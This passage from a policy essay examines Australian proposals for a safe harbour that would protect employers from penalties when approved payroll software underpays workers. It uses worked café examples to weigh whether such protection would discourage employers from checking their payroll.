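| US section 259, close to an immunity | Whether it relied in good faith on a written ruling | $10,000 if it did | Nothing if it did |
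| Reasonable-care defence | Whether a court finds that it took enough care | $58,000 if so, $118,000 if not | $48,000 |
| Presumption of reasonable care | Whether the other side proves carelessness | $58,000 if not, $118,000 if so | $48,000 |
| Mitigating factor | How far the court lowers the penalty | $58,000 to $118,000 | $48,000 |
| US section 260 | Good faith, reasonable grounds and the court's discretion | $58,000 to $106,000 | $48,000 to $96,000 |
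| Business Council's self-report scheme | Whether the Ombudsman accepts the report | $58,000, or $118,000 if a union can still win the penalty | $48,000 |
| Regulator's promise, if the Ombudsman made one like the ATO's | Whether a worker or union sues anyway | $58,000 if nobody does, $118,000 if someone wins the penalty | $48,000 |

### The cliff effect

A safe harbour often removes the whole penalty from an employer that meets its conditions and none of it from an employer that falls just short. Under such a safe harbour, an employer that already meets the conditions gains no further protection by being more careful.

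Suppose the safe harbour requires the café to install software updates within a fortnight and have a manager sign off each pay run. The café does both and pays no penalty. But sign-off was unlikely to reveal the missing $40, because every pay run had the same error. Working out a single pay slip by hand from the award could have revealed it in the first week, when the café owed $800, but would not have reduced the penalty, which was already zero. The back pay and the repair bill may still give the café a reason to check, but the penalty no longer does.

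Employers that cannot meet every condition get no protection for meeting some of them. If the conditions also included an outside audit for $8,000 a year, the café might decide that it could not afford one. The safe harbour would then give it no reason to install updates promptly or sign off pay runs.

A court's power to reduce the penalty can help employers that don't meet a safe harbour's conditions, and American law combines the two. An employer with a written ruling can rely on the safe harbour in section 259, while one that acted on telephone advice may still get some relief from a court under section 260. Even with that relief, the café would pay at least $58,000 without the written ruling, compared with $10,000 with it.

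Lawmakers could reduce the penalty in steps rather than all at once. They might take $15,000 off the café's penalty for each of four measures: prompt updates, sign-off, recalculating a sample of pay slips by hand, and an outside audit. With the first two in place, the café would face a $30,000 penalty for an error, and each further measure would still reduce that by $15,000.

Under the ATO's system, an employer that does not qualify as low risk is generally rated medium risk if it clears the unpaid super within 28 days after the end of the quarter, and high risk if it does not. For a payment missed in July 2026, the deadline was 28 October, so such an employer would generally get the same medium rating whether it paid in August or on the last day. The charge for late super includes interest, though, so waiting could still cost it something.

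Cliffs also have advantages. A small employer can read a short list and know where it stands, but it cannot know how a court will weigh its conduct years later. If the list included recalculating a pay slip by hand, the café would risk the whole $60,000 penalty by skipping that check, four times what it would risk under the sliding scale. A cliff therefore does least harm when the list includes a check that would find the error. But a fixed list can become outdated. Conditions written for late updates and wrong settings might not cover a chatbot whose answers vary from day to day.

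A reasonable-care defence is also all or nothing, but the required level of care is less clear. An employer unsure exactly how much care a court will expect has some reason to do a little more than it thinks necessary. It may also spend money on checks that achieve little, or decide the standard is too vague to be worth pursuing.

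## Australian proposals to protect employers who use approved payroll software

Since 2018, officials, consultants and a software firm have proposed at least five ways to protect Australian employers whose payroll software gets pay wrong. Most depend on approved software, meaning software that a regulator, or a body it recognises, has tested and accepted for a stated use. None appears to have become law. The proposals differ in whom they would protect, what an employer would have to do first, which consequences it would escape and what it would still owe. Few specify what would end the protection.

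### The small business ombudsman's plan

The best-known proposal came from Kate Carnell, then the Australian Small Business and Family Enterprise Ombudsman. Her office, ASBFEO, represents small firms within government. It is separate from the Fair Work Ombudsman and does not enforce workplace law.

An early proposal, in ASBFEO's *Workplace Relations* (2018), was for the Fair Work Ombudsman to build an online tool, perhaps with accounting software firms, that would pick the right award, calculate pay, record hours and produce pay slips. A small business that followed the tool and kept time and wage records would have to make up any underpayment, but would not be prosecuted, penalised or fined. The same would apply to a business that had followed advice from an organisation the Fair Work Ombudsman endorsed, such as an industry association.

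The office listed this idea separately from its proposed changes to legislation, so it probably had in mind a promise by the regulator, the Fair Work Ombudsman, not to seek a penalty. A worker or union could still have asked a court for one.

Carnell went further in May 2020, in ASBFEO's *COVID 19 Recovery Plan* (2020). She wanted the Fair Work Ombudsman to endorse private "regtech" (software that helps people follow rules) instead of building its own, perhaps starting with the largest awards. She argued that the awards were complex. The plan gives the example of a man who opens a small sightseeing airline and hires seven ground staff. Their award has 38 classifications, an apprentice's pay under it depends on 24 variables, and his two pilots come under a different award.

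The plan also noted that large businesses with payroll teams and software still get pay wrong, so small ones can't be expected to get it right every time. This is a fair reason for leniency but a weaker reason for protection that depends on using software, because it implies that having software is not much evidence that an employer pays correctly.

The protection would at first have covered eligible businesses that made a mistake after relying on tools, information or advice from the government. Once the Fair Work Ombudsman had endorsed a product, businesses that used it would also have qualified. Protected businesses would have been presumed to have acted in good faith, and would have repaid the wages without additional penalties unless someone could reasonably show otherwise. A café owner who never looked at a pay slip would probably have kept her protection, because neglect is not usually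 bad faith.

In July 2020 a Senate committee asked how accreditation would work. The *Interim report* (2020) of the Senate Select Committee on Financial Technology and Regulatory Technology reproduces the Fair Work Ombudsman's answer. The Ombudsman would write a package of tests for each award. Software firms would run the tests on their products and send in the results, and the Ombudsman would publish a list of the products that passed. The Ombudsman could change the tests and repeat them regularly to keep up with new software versions and new readings of the law.

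Under the invented shop award, one test might be the eleven-hour Saturday shift, which should pay $419. A program that paid the last two hours at the Saturday rate would return $405 and fail. But a good test package would need many shifts. Testing all 38 airline classifications on a weekday, a Saturday, a Sunday and a public holiday, each with and without overtime, would take 304 pay slips, even without allowances or apprentices. The firms would also know the tests in advance, so a program could pass every listed shift and get an unlisted one wrong. The regulator could reduce this risk by running some unpublished tests itself.

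The July answer also tightened the condition for protection, from good faith to having "correctly used" the accredited product. If the café owner gave a worker the wrong classification by honest mistake, the May version would protect her, but the July version probably would not, because she entered the wrong information. The July version would mainly protect employers from the vendor's mistakes, such as coding defects and late updates.

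Carnell's plan also did not define an eligible business. The *Fair Work Act* counts an employer as small if it has fewer than 15 employees, but the plan used a turnover below $10 million for government contracts. A café with 20 workers could easily be small by the second test but not the first. The July answer also did not cover what happens when a product loses its accreditation. If the Ombudsman removed a program from the list in March and the café's owner kept using it until June, she might lose her protection in March, or only when she learned of the removal.

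### Certified settings and binding rulings

In 2020 the attorney-general, Christian Porter, set up confidential industrial relations talks between unions and employer groups. Guardian Australia's *Payroll software could protect employers who commit accidental wage theft, ombudsman says* reported that participants had discussed Carnell's idea.

*Simplifying award compliance with technology*, by Sofrà and Ferdinands of the consulting firm KPMG, reports that one of the government's working groups considered a related scheme. The Fair Work Ombudsman would certify default payroll settings for each award, which would give employers a safe harbour. Their description does not limit the scheme to small businesses or specify which penalties employers would avoid.

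Certified settings would prevent some errors that tests of the program alone would miss. A vendor could no longer sell shops a program in which overtime starts after ten hours when the award requires nine, and leave each shop to learn from the manual that it must change the setting. But many employers have good reasons to change a default, such as paying above the award. The scheme would have to specify whether an employer that changed one setting lost protection for that setting or for the whole payroll.

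A KPMG discussion paper proposed "payroll coding rules" for each award, which the Fair Work Ombudsman or the Fair Work Commission would write and businesses would adopt when they set up their payroll. The rules would cover cases in which several loadings apply at once. KPMG had been a technical expert at the talks, but it lost its place at two sessions because of the paper. The paper also proposed letting employers cut hours, so the software ideas may not have been the reason.

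Suppose a casual worker under the shop award works on a Saturday, and the casual and Saturday loadings are both 25 per cent. Adding the loadings together raises the $28 rate to $42, while applying the second on top of the first raises it to $43.75. A programmer has to choose one method, and an official rule would at least mean that every payroll program used the same one.

KPMG also wanted the Fair Work Ombudsman to make binding rulings, so that ambiguous provisions could not lead to claims for back pay. This would go further than Carnell's shield, because it would cost workers money. For example, the Ombudsman might rule that only continuous overtime counts towards the $20 meal allowance, which would exclude the shop assistant who works 40 minutes of overtime before her shift and 40 minutes after it. If a court later disagreed, she could normally claim $20 for every such shift in the past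 six years. Under KPMG's proposal she would presumably get nothing for those shifts.

Carnell's office also suggested binding rulings, but from the Commission, in answer to difficult questions from software firms, and it did not propose that they cancel back pay. The Commission seems the better choice because it writes the awards, whereas the Ombudsman enforces them and would be ruling on provisions it might later sue over. The Commission can also amend an unclear clause for the future, which would give employers most of the certainty they need without taking away pay that workers have already earned.

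### Tanda's ratings and penalty factor

Tanda, a Brisbane company that sells software for rosters, timesheets and pay calculations, told the Senate committee that it preferred a rating system to formal accreditation. The government would measure and publish how far each off-the-shelf product gave compliant results when customers used it properly. With a rating, the government would not have to decide whether a program that gets 98 per cent of test shifts right should pass. Each product would need a separate rating for each award, though, because a program can give correct results for shops but not for airlines.

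Roderick Schneider, Tanda's head of strategic partnerships, argued that the Fair Work Ombudsman could easily do the legal work because it already interprets awards when it takes employers to court. He said it could publish its interpretations earlier to remove the doubt. This would help employers that want to follow the regulator's view, but not all do. The Ombudsman had rejected the averaging of salaries before the Woolworths and Coles ruling, and some employers averaged anyway.

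Tanda wanted the *Fair Work Act* amended to require courts to consider an employer's investment in compliant payroll technology when setting a civil penalty. It did not ask for a safe harbour. The employer would still owe all the back pay, and the court would decide what penalty, if any, was appropriate. Courts can already consider this investment, so the amendment would only make doing so compulsory.

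Suppose the café faces a $60,000 penalty and the court cuts it by a quarter because the owner bought good software. The café's total bill, including $48,000 in back pay and $10,000 for repairs, falls from $118,000 to $103,000. The court could make a smaller cut if she had ignored complaints, so she would still have a reason to look into them. The proposal's weakness is that it rewards a purchase, and an owner can buy excellent software and never install an update. Tanda, which sells such software, had an obvious interest in rewarding investment. Rewarding owners for checking the results would be closer to what workers need.

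### The Senate committee's recommendation

In its interim report, published in September 2020, the committee supported the use of regtech to help small businesses follow awards, and it summarised Carnell's accreditation scheme and Tanda's ratings in its conclusions. But it said it did "not have a clear view at this stage" on how to balance the interests involved. Its eighth recommendation was only that the government explore ways to promote regtech that would help small and medium-sized firms comply with awards.

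The committee therefore neither endorsed nor rejected a safe harbour, and it did not mention Tanda's penalty factor in its recommendation. Labor senators published a dissenting report on several other recommendations, including those on digital identity and company meetings, but did not contest this one. This is little evidence of their view on a safe harbour, since the recommendation did not contain one.

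### The 2021 roadmap

The government explored the options through the consultancy Portable, whose *Regulatory technology roadmap* appeared in April 2021. Portable interviewed small business owners and held workshops with government agencies, software firms and others. The roadmap listed protection from penalties for "unintentional mistakes or errors in the software" as one of several policies to consider in the medium term, meaning in two to five years. On that timetable, the government would have drafted a policy by April 2026.

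Portable included the protection mainly to increase the use of payroll software by giving businesses confidence in it. It listed two other ways to increase use, a low-cost product for businesses with few staff and vouchers towards the price. Either could lead more employers to use good software without changing who pays when it fails. Portable also warned that businesses might not know about the software, see its value or use it.

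The option had two limits. The first was that employers that intentionally entered incorrect data could still face a penalty, but this would not cover a wide range of careless errors. For example, an employer that promotes a shop assistant and forgets for three years to change her classification might escape the penalty because the error was not intentional. The second limit was that "nothing can extinguish an employee's right to recover any underpayment", which rules out KPMG's plan to block claims for back pay.

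Portable also warned that a change in enforcement policy might make it hard to tell software errors from non-compliance by the business. An inspector who finds that overtime starts after ten hours instead of nine would need to know whether the vendor or the employer chose that setting, and when, which a pay slip does not show. A safe harbour could require approved software to log every change to its settings, including who made it and when. The log would separate many vendor faults from employer faults, but it would not show that a supervisor had told someone to leave an hour off the timesheet.

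Portable also suggested requiring businesses that had broken the rules to use award software as a penalty. This makes sense by itself, since an employer that has underpaid its staff probably needs a better system. But combined with the shield, an order from a court or regulator to use the software would give an offender protection it did not have before. The drafters could avoid this by withholding the shield from offenders for a few years.

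Many software firms told Portable that they feared liability for automated award calculations, particularly for complex clauses. Some products might also count as giving advice. Portable suggested regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings in which developers could test their interpretations with the regulator before releasing them. Sandbox testing could reveal many of the same coding defects as Carnell's tests, without promising employers any protection.

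Portable expected calculations to remain hard to automate where staff work shifts or where hours, locations and allowances vary. Employers in those industries are the most likely to make mistakes and so have the most to gain from protection. Under any proposal for approved software, however, regulators would probably find these employers' software the hardest to approve.

The table compares the proposals by the five parts of a safe harbour. "Open" means that the published accounts do not settle the point.

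| Proposal | Who gets protection | What the employer must do first | What it escapes | What it still owes | What ends the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASBFEO, 2018 | Small businesses | Follow the official tool and keep records, or follow endorsed advice | Prosecution, penalties and fines | Back pay | Open |
| ASBFEO, May 2020 | "Eligible" small businesses | Rely in good faith on government tools or endorsed software | Additional penalties | Back pay | Proof of bad faith |
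| ASBFEO, July 2020 | Small businesses | Use an accredited product correctly | Prosecution and additional penalties | Back pay | Open |
| Working group's certified settings | Employers, apparently of any size | Use the certified settings for the award | Open | Open | Open |
| KPMG's binding rulings | Employers with an ambiguous award clause | Presumably follow the ruling | Claims for back pay on that clause | Pay as the ruling requires | Open |
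| Tanda's penalty factor | Employers that invest in compliant software | Make the investment | Nothing automatically, as the court decides | Back pay and any penalty | Not applicable |
| Portable's option | Businesses that use award software | Avoid entering false data on purpose | Penalties for unintentional mistakes or software errors | Back pay | Open |

No proposal in the table would have required the employer to check any results. Carnell's 2018 version came closest, because it required records of time and wages, which someone could later use to check the pay.

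### What the government funded instead

The government's $9.9 million package of May 2021 was for the first steps in the roadmap. Sofrà and Ferdinands expected the money to speed up work on a safe harbour, but the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations said it would pay for the feed of award data and, from 2022, grants for feasibility studies and prototypes.

The feed would come from the Fair Work Commission's pay database, which holds the minimum dollar amounts for pay, allowances and penalty rates. When Portable wrote, the database was available only as spreadsheets, so software firms had to check for changes and enter them by hand. An interface to the database should reduce errors from late or mistyped rates, but it would supply only the amounts, not the rules for when each one applies. For example, a program could get the $35 Saturday rate from it but not the rule that overtime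 starts after nine hours. Portable proposed a second interface for these rules, based on the Fair Work Ombudsman's online pay calculator. It warned that the Ombudsman would then be responsible for the accuracy of its interpretation, which others might challenge.

The department also set up a standing group on award software, which met every two months. Unions and employer representatives had helped design the roadmap, but the new group's members came from government and the software industry. That membership suits technical questions such as data formats, but the group would be poorly suited to deciding on a safe harbour, because the people who would bear the cost of an undetected error would not be represented.

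As of October 2026, Australia does not appear to have enacted a safe harbour for employers who use approved payroll software. The small business Code and the cooperation agreements protect employers only from criminal referral, and neither requires employers to use approved software. An employer can therefore still face the ordinary civil penalty if reputable software causes underpayments.

### What employers have asked for since 2025

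Recent requests have mostly concerned other kinds of relief. In October 2025 the Council of Small Business Organisations Australia (COSBOA, 2025) asked the government to soften Payday Super, the rule on prompt superannuation payments. It wanted employers that had paid on time to avoid penalties when a super fund's error or a clearing house's delay held up the money. It also wanted to postpone the full system until at least July 2030, but the rule started in July 2026.

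This request is narrower than Carnell's plan and easier to defend. The employer has already sent the right amount, and the fault lies in a system it did not configure and cannot inspect. A bank record would show whether the employer had met the condition. The request would not obviously help an employer whose own payroll program calculated too little super, since that employer would have paid too little. The tax office's promise not to pursue low-risk employers in the first year gives some similar relief, but only as enforcement policy.

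COSBOA also complained that a proposed disclosure form would not connect with payroll software, so employers would have to re-enter their data by hand. Its complaint was about paperwork, but retyping figures can also introduce errors into correct pay data.

In February 2026, ASBFEO, now under Bruce Billson, made a submission to the review of the Closing Loopholes Acts, which had made intentional underpayment a crime. The submission, *Review of the Closing Loopholes Acts* (2026), did not repeat Carnell's request for a software shield. Billson welcomed the small business Code but noted that it leaves employers exposed to civil penalties. He considered it insufficient because it reassures employers without guiding them, and he asked for examples of what counts as intentional underpayment.

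He also asked the Fair Work Ombudsman to turn its written guide to self-auditing into an interactive tool. The tool would be kept up to date with the law, could use the payroll data that employers already report to the tax office, and would guide employers through complex calculations. It resembles the official tool that the office wanted in 2018, but it would not promise protection. It could also do more for human supervision than the earlier proposals, because an owner could work out a few pay slips with it and compare them with her payroll program's results. This check works only if she does not copy the program's settings or mistakes into the tool.

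However, Billson's submission went further than Carnell's plan on penalties. It described an approach in which regulators would use penalties only as a last resort for "repeated, intentional wrongdoing". Taken literally, this would spare every employer that underpaid its staff by accident, whether or not it used accredited software.

### What the unions have said

According to Sofrà and Ferdinands, unions opposed the working group's scheme for certified settings, arguing that it would not protect workers from underpayments that arise outside the payroll system, such as unpaid work "off the clock". The unions also said it would not deal with breaches of enterprise agreements, which set pay and conditions at particular workplaces. Sofrà and Ferdinands are consultants who thought the scheme would simplify compliance, and the unions may have had other reasons for opposing it.

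The first objection is fairly strong, and Sofrà and Ferdinands provide some evidence for it. Their investigations consistently traced errors more to missing payroll procedures than to limits in the technology. Hours recorded in one system did not match those in another, and classifications went out of date as duties changed. Certified settings would calculate the wrong pay from such data. Still, a scheme can be useful without preventing every kind of underpayment. The unions' point counts against a safe harbour mainly if employers would also escape penalties for errors that certification cannot prevent. A safe harbour limited to faults in the certified settings would avoid that, if inspectors could distinguish those faults from other errors.

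The second objection is easier to answer, because lawmakers could exclude enterprise agreements from the safe harbour. The protection would then do little for employers like the Wesfarmers companies, which had to apply a mix of awards and agreements.

Other union statements from the period were about pay and penalties more broadly. The Australian Council of Trade Unions, which describes itself as the national body for 37 affiliates with nearly 2 million members (ACTU, 2026), launched a campaign during the 2020 talks and accused big business of using "flexibility" as code for cutting wages. Guardian Australia reported that unions wanted higher penalties for underpayment and had warned that no worker should end up worse off. Its reporter expected them to resist Carnell's plan fiercely, but did not quote any union on it.

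Unions and large employers partly agreed on higher penalties. The Business Council of Australia, which had proposed the self-report scheme, also saw a case for raising the maximum civil penalties for breaches of workplace laws, and for criminal sanctions in the most serious cases. It wanted employers whose breaches were unintentional to be treated separately, so the dispute was largely over who should face the higher penalties.

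In a submission to a Senate inquiry into underpayment, Unions NSW, the union body for New South Wales, sought access for unions to the data in employers' payroll systems, according to iTnews' *Unions eye payroll system data access to arrest underpayments*. Union officials could not correct the payroll, but they could compare it with the hours members remembered working, which might reveal unrecorded hours that certified software would miss. A safe harbour could make this access a condition of protection, although employers would probably object on grounds of privacy and cost.

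## The argument that a safe harbour weakens human supervision

Critics of a payroll safe harbour argue that an employer that no longer risks a penalty for its software's mistakes will put less effort into finding them. The argument has four premises:

1. Employers check their payroll partly to avoid penalties.
2. A safe harbour removes much of what an employer saves by checking.
3. The other reasons to check, such as back pay, repair costs, reputation and staff goodwill, are too weak to replace the penalty.
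4. Checking would have caught the errors.

If all four hold, a safe harbour leaves more workers underpaid for longer. How far each one holds depends on the employer and the error.

### Do employers check to avoid penalties?

Economists who study law enforcement usually assume that people weigh what they gain from a harmful act against the punishment and the chance of getting caught. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, survey this research, which goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789. The basic rule is that a fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. If an underpayment costs workers $48,000 and half of such underpayments are detected, an employer that is caught should pay $96,000, half as back pay and half as a penalty, so that it pays $48,000 on average. The same reasoning applies to accidents, because an employer that expects to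 pay for the harm it causes has a reason to spend money preventing it.

However, people respond to the penalty they think they face, so an owner who has never heard of the civil penalty won't check her payroll because of it. In COSBOA's research, about half of small businesses were unaware of recent changes to workplace law, and a safe harbour might change little for them. They might even first learn of the penalty from an advertisement for software that protects them from it.

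Many employers would check even if there were no penalty, because they think it wrong to underpay people. Polinsky and Shavell accept that moral rules do some of what the law does, through guilt and other people's disapproval. But neither works well on a hidden software error. An owner can't feel guilty about a shortfall she doesn't know about, and her staff can't disapprove of it until somebody works out what they should have been paid.

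*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) gives the premise some theoretical support. It is a mathematical model of a person who divides a task between her own work and an AI tool, and who gets better at the task by practising it. Using the tool carries a loss, which is larger if somebody detects its use. For a tool with a competence of 0.9 out of 1, the loss is 0.01 undetected and 0.10 detected. An even chance of detection raises the average loss to 0.055, so she relies on the tool less and practises more than she would without detection. The analogy with payroll is loose, because the model penalises the use of AI and the civil penalty punishes underpayment.

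In the same model, a person's starting point can determine whether she comes to rely on the tool or to work independently. If payroll clerks behave like this, a firm that stopped working out pay by hand during a five-year safe harbour might have nobody left who could do it when the protection ended.

In some experiments, people who had to answer for their accuracy checked a machine more carefully. Penalties plausibly have a similar effect on large employers, whose lawyers tell them what they risk. The effect is probably much weaker on a café owner who does their own payroll.

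### How much a check saves

The hypothetical café whose software underpays 20 workers by $40 a week for 60 weeks shows what a penalty adds. Let B be the back pay ($48,000), F the civil penalty ($60,000), R the cost of repairs ($10,000) and q the chance that somebody discovers the error. If nobody does, the café keeps the $48,000. If somebody does, it pays all three sums. Compared with paying correctly from the start, the average cost of leaving the error alone is:

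q(B + F + R) − B

If q is 0.5, the café keeps the $48,000 but pays half of $118,000 on average, or $59,000, so it loses $11,000. A safe harbour removes F, so the café pays half of $58,000 on average, or $29,000, and gains $19,000.

Suppose an outside payroll specialist charges $6,000 to check the café's settings, classifications and hours, and would certainly find any error before the first pay run. Without a safe harbour, the check saves the café $11,000 if there is an error, so it pays for itself only if the chance of an error is above about 55 per cent ($6,000 divided by $11,000). With a safe harbour it never pays for itself, because correcting the error would lose the café an average gain of $19,000.

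Few employers would pay $6,000 on those terms, so it matters whether a cheaper check would do. If the owner had someone work out a dozen pay slips from the award at $50 each, the $600 would be worth spending whenever the chance of an error was above about 5.5 per cent. The same mistake affects all her staff, so a single pay slip would reveal it. Under the safe harbour, even a free check would leave her worse off financially. The safe harbour therefore does the most harm by discouraging cheap, routine checks, the ones a small employer might plausibly make.

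These sums describe an owner who counts her workers' missing wages as a gain. Few owners think like that, and one who did would run a legal risk. If she believed that an underpayment was more likely than not and still didn't look, a court might find her reckless, which raises the maximum penalty tenfold. She might also fail a good-faith condition. The sums better describe a business that never works them out but stops paying for checks when it sees no benefit from them.

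The result depends heavily on q. The table gives the café's average result from leaving the error alone, compared with paying correctly.

| Chance that somebody discovers the error | With the civil penalty | With a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Gains $18,500 | Gains $33,500 |
| 50% | Loses $11,000 | Gains $19,000 |
| 75% | Loses $40,500 | Gains $4,500 |
| 90% | Loses $58,200 | Loses $4,200 |

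The café loses money by not checking once q passes 41 per cent without a safe harbour, or 83 per cent with one. Between those figures, the safe harbour turns a loss into a gain, as the critics claim. Below 41 per cent, a $60,000 penalty is too small to make checking worthwhile even without a safe harbour. At 25 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed $134,000, which is far below the legal maximum.

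Small errors are hard to discover, so their q is probably low. The Wesfarmers companies, for example, took nine years to notice theirs. In such cases, better pay records or inspections might improve supervision more than a larger penalty or refusing a safe harbour would.

A penalty on an employer can also make its software vendor more careful. Polinsky and Shavell point out that when a firm and its agent can bargain, it often makes no difference which of them the law fines, because they can shift the cost by contract. A supermarket chain could require its vendor to cover any penalty caused by a coding defect, which would give the vendor more reason to test the code. A safe harbour would weaken that incentive by leaving the chain with fewer penalties to pass on. A café that accepts a vendor's standard terms can't bargain in this way, so a safe harbour for small employers would do little to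 reduce vendors' care.

### Back pay, reputation and goodwill

Back pay alone rarely gives the café a financial reason to check, because it would have owed that money anyway and pays it only if somebody finds the error. Interest adds some incentive, though part of it only makes up for the delay. In the example, the only real extra cost of discovery under a safe harbour is the $10,000 for repairs.

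Losing the trust of staff and customers can cost more. With an even chance of discovery, these losses would have to reach $38,000, or $1,900 for each of the café's 20 workers, before it lost money by not checking. If it costs $3,800 to replace someone, ten of them would have to leave. A café might lose that many staff over a deliberate fraud, but probably not over an honest mistake that it corrected and apologised for.

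Large, well-known companies have more to lose from bad publicity. Woolworths had to answer for its payroll in the national news, and a safe harbour would not have prevented that. The premise that the remaining incentives are too weak is therefore least convincing for the biggest employers. But some of the bad publicity comes from the penalty itself, because a court order attracts news coverage that a quiet repayment might not.

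Software errors can also overpay workers, and the employer bears that loss, so it will keep looking for overpayments. Suppose that an error is equally likely to overpay or underpay the café's staff by $48,000, and that nobody would otherwise notice an overpayment. Without a safe harbour, checking for both kinds of error saves the café an average of $29,500 per error, and checking for overpayments alone saves $24,000. With a safe harbour, checking for both saves only $14,500, while checking for overpayments alone still saves $24,000. The café would then do better to look just for overpayments, perhaps by having the software flag only high pay slips.

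This helps workers a little. Somebody who recalculates a pay slip from the award to check whether it is too high will also find out if it is too low. Once she knows about an underpayment, leaving it uncorrected could be a crime. But flagging high pay slips takes much less work than recalculating them, and it will never reveal a $40 underpayment.

### Would a check have caught the error?

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) criticises a draft of the EU's AI Act, arguing that people are poor at overseeing some automated systems. It says these systems produce too many results for anyone to check them all, so people have to rely on samples, which easily miss rare failures. People may also react too slowly to prevent the harm, and experts who could do better are expensive and find the work dull. The paper argues that oversight is useful only for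 faults that cause bad results systematically, and only if somebody recognises the pattern.

Payroll mostly passes that test, because coding defects and wrong settings cause the same errors repeatedly and the award usually specifies the correct pay. Speed also matters less than in medicine, because an employer can repay wages a month late but nobody can undo a wrong dose. The premise is weaker for unrecorded hours and ambiguous clauses, which even a careful checker can miss.

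A check is worth less if it can miss errors. If the specialist has only an even chance of finding the café's error, her $6,000 check saves an average of $5,500 when there is an error, so it is not worth its cost even if an error is certain and there is no safe harbour. For errors this hard to find, a safe harbour would remove an incentive to check that was already too weak.

Supporters could go further and say that punishing an employer for an error that no check would have caught is pointless. That is a good argument about fairness, but penalties can also encourage precautions other than checking. An employer that fears a penalty may choose a better vendor, keep cleaner records of hours or simplify its rosters. Kretschmer and colleagues doubted human oversight but still wanted firms to be liable for harmful results, because liability gives firms a reason to manage the data that goes into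 a system and to be able to correct it.

### If protection leads more employers to use software

Supporters of a safe harbour have a strong reply even if all four premises are true. A safe harbour might persuade employers who work out pay by hand to buy approved software, which may be more accurate than they are even if nobody checks it.

Suppose, using invented rates, that 20 per cent of employers who calculate pay by hand make an error each year, compared with 5 per cent of those who use software and check it, and 8 per cent of those who use software without checking it. If 40 per cent of employers use software and all of them check it, the overall error rate is 14 per cent. If a safe harbour raises software use to 70 per cent and everybody stops checking, the rate falls to 11.6 per cent. Workers are better off on the whole, although the staff of employers who used to check are worse off.

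The break-even point is 50 per cent, so in this example the safe harbour helps if it persuades more than another tenth of employers to use software. This is possible only because few employers used it before. If 80 per cent of employers already use software and check it, the error rate is 8 per cent, and a safe harbour that ended all checking could only match that rate if every remaining employer switched to software. The reply therefore suits small firms better than large ones, which probably use software already because they can hardly pay thousands of people by hand.

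The result also depends on how many errors checking prevents. If unchecked software went wrong 12 per cent of the time instead of 8, the overall error rate at 70 per cent use would be 14.4 per cent, which is higher than at the start.

Governments can encourage the use of software in other ways, such as the vouchers Portable suggested. If vouchers raised use to 70 per cent while employers kept checking, the error rate would be 9.5 per cent. Supporters of a safe harbour need to explain why it would raise use more than vouchers would, and whether the difference would make up for the lost checks.

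Polinsky and Shavell describe a related problem with rules that free people from liability if they meet a standard. People who meet the standard don't pay for the harm they still cause, so they do too much of the activity. The effect would be smaller here because an employer with a safe harbour still owes back pay. But the employer might move a complicated roster to approved software that handles the award badly, when an experienced payroll officer would have made fewer mistakes.

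Error rates also do not show how the errors are distributed. Employers who calculate pay by hand make different mistakes at different times, but if 700 cafés use the same approved program, one defect causes all of them to underpay their staff in the same week. If each café underpaid its staff by $48,000, the total shortfall would be $33.6 million.

A shared fault is easier to find if a few people are looking. If each of the 700 cafés had a 1 per cent chance of noticing it in a year, the chance that at least one would notice is 99.9 per cent. If a safe harbour cut each café's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one would notice would fall to about half. Once a café noticed the fault, the vendor could correct the program for everyone, but only if the café reported it instead of just adjusting its own settings.

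No single café has much reason to do this for the others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that each business using AI agents bears the full cost of its own checking, while most of the benefit goes to others through the tools, precedents and knowledge it produces. In the paper's model, businesses check too little whenever liability is imperfect, and as liability weakens, their effort falls towards zero because each relies on the others. The model doesn't measure how fast this would happen, and a payroll safe harbour wouldn't reach that extreme because employers would still owe back pay. But the model suggests that businesses check too little even without a safe harbour.

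Someone who serves all 700 cafés could check more cheaply. The regulator could check approved products using test shifts that it doesn't publish, or the law could fine the vendor instead of the employer. Kretschmer and colleagues propose dividing liability for AI according to the source of the problem. For example, if a country changes its number plates, the developer of a plate-reading system should have to update it, while a car park using the system should deal with drivers who show it fake plates. By the same logic, a payroll vendor would be liable for missing the July pay rise and a café for entering the wrong hours.

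### Protecting only employers that check

A safe harbour could also require the employer to check. If the café were protected only when someone had worked out a sample of pay slips by hand, an owner who skipped this would again risk the penalty, which gives the owner a reason to check. A café that checked and still missed an error would owe back pay but no penalty.

Economists have a good reason to like such a rule. A café owner can't spread the risk of a $60,000 penalty as a supermarket chain can, and might spend more on insurance or precautions than the risk justifies. Polinsky and Shavell note that a fault-based rule spares careful people this risk, as long as courts can identify the right level of care and don't make too many mistakes about who met it.

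*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of leading AI companies, describes similar rules elsewhere that reduce or waive penalties for organisations that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. Serious or bad-faith cases don't qualify. Unlike the Australian software proposals, which reward buying a product, these rules reward looking for errors.

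An employer can meet a condition without doing what it was for, and if the condition is badly drafted, that can be the most profitable choice. Suppose the café could satisfy the rule by paying $500 for a signed form that says somebody checked the payroll. The form would not correct any error, but it would protect the café from the penalty, and that protection is worth $30,000 on average when q is 0.5. A real check for $6,000 would save the café only $11,000, since it would have to start paying the right wages. The café does better with the form whatever the chance of an error.

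If inspectors exposed the form as worthless every time an underpayment was discovered, the advantage would mostly disappear, but the café would still choose the form unless it thought an error was more than 50 per cent likely. For the café to choose a genuine check, the check also has to be cheap.

A workable condition would have to specify at least who checks, what they check, how often and what happens next. The café's condition might require someone who did not set up the payroll to pick five pay slips at random each quarter, confirm the hours and duties with the workers, and work out the pay from the award without looking at the software's settings. That person would keep the calculations for six years, the period that a claim for back pay can cover. If they found an error, the café would correct it for everyone affected and tell the vendor and the regulator.

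If a checker reviews five random pay slips out of 20 each quarter, an error that affects all the staff is certain to turn up in the first quarter, as long as she gets her sums right. An error that affects four workers has about a 72 per cent chance of turning up each quarter, and one that affects a single worker has a 25 per cent chance. At $50 a pay slip, the check would cost $1,000 a year.

The protection should also end for later pay runs if the employer learns of a fault and doesn't correct it. Some American sales-tax rules similarly end a seller's protection some time after the state notifies the seller of an error.

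Gaube and colleagues stress that effective oversight doesn't arise by accident. They also take into account the risks that human intervention introduces, so a good safe-harbour condition should require the checker to record her changes and have somebody review them.

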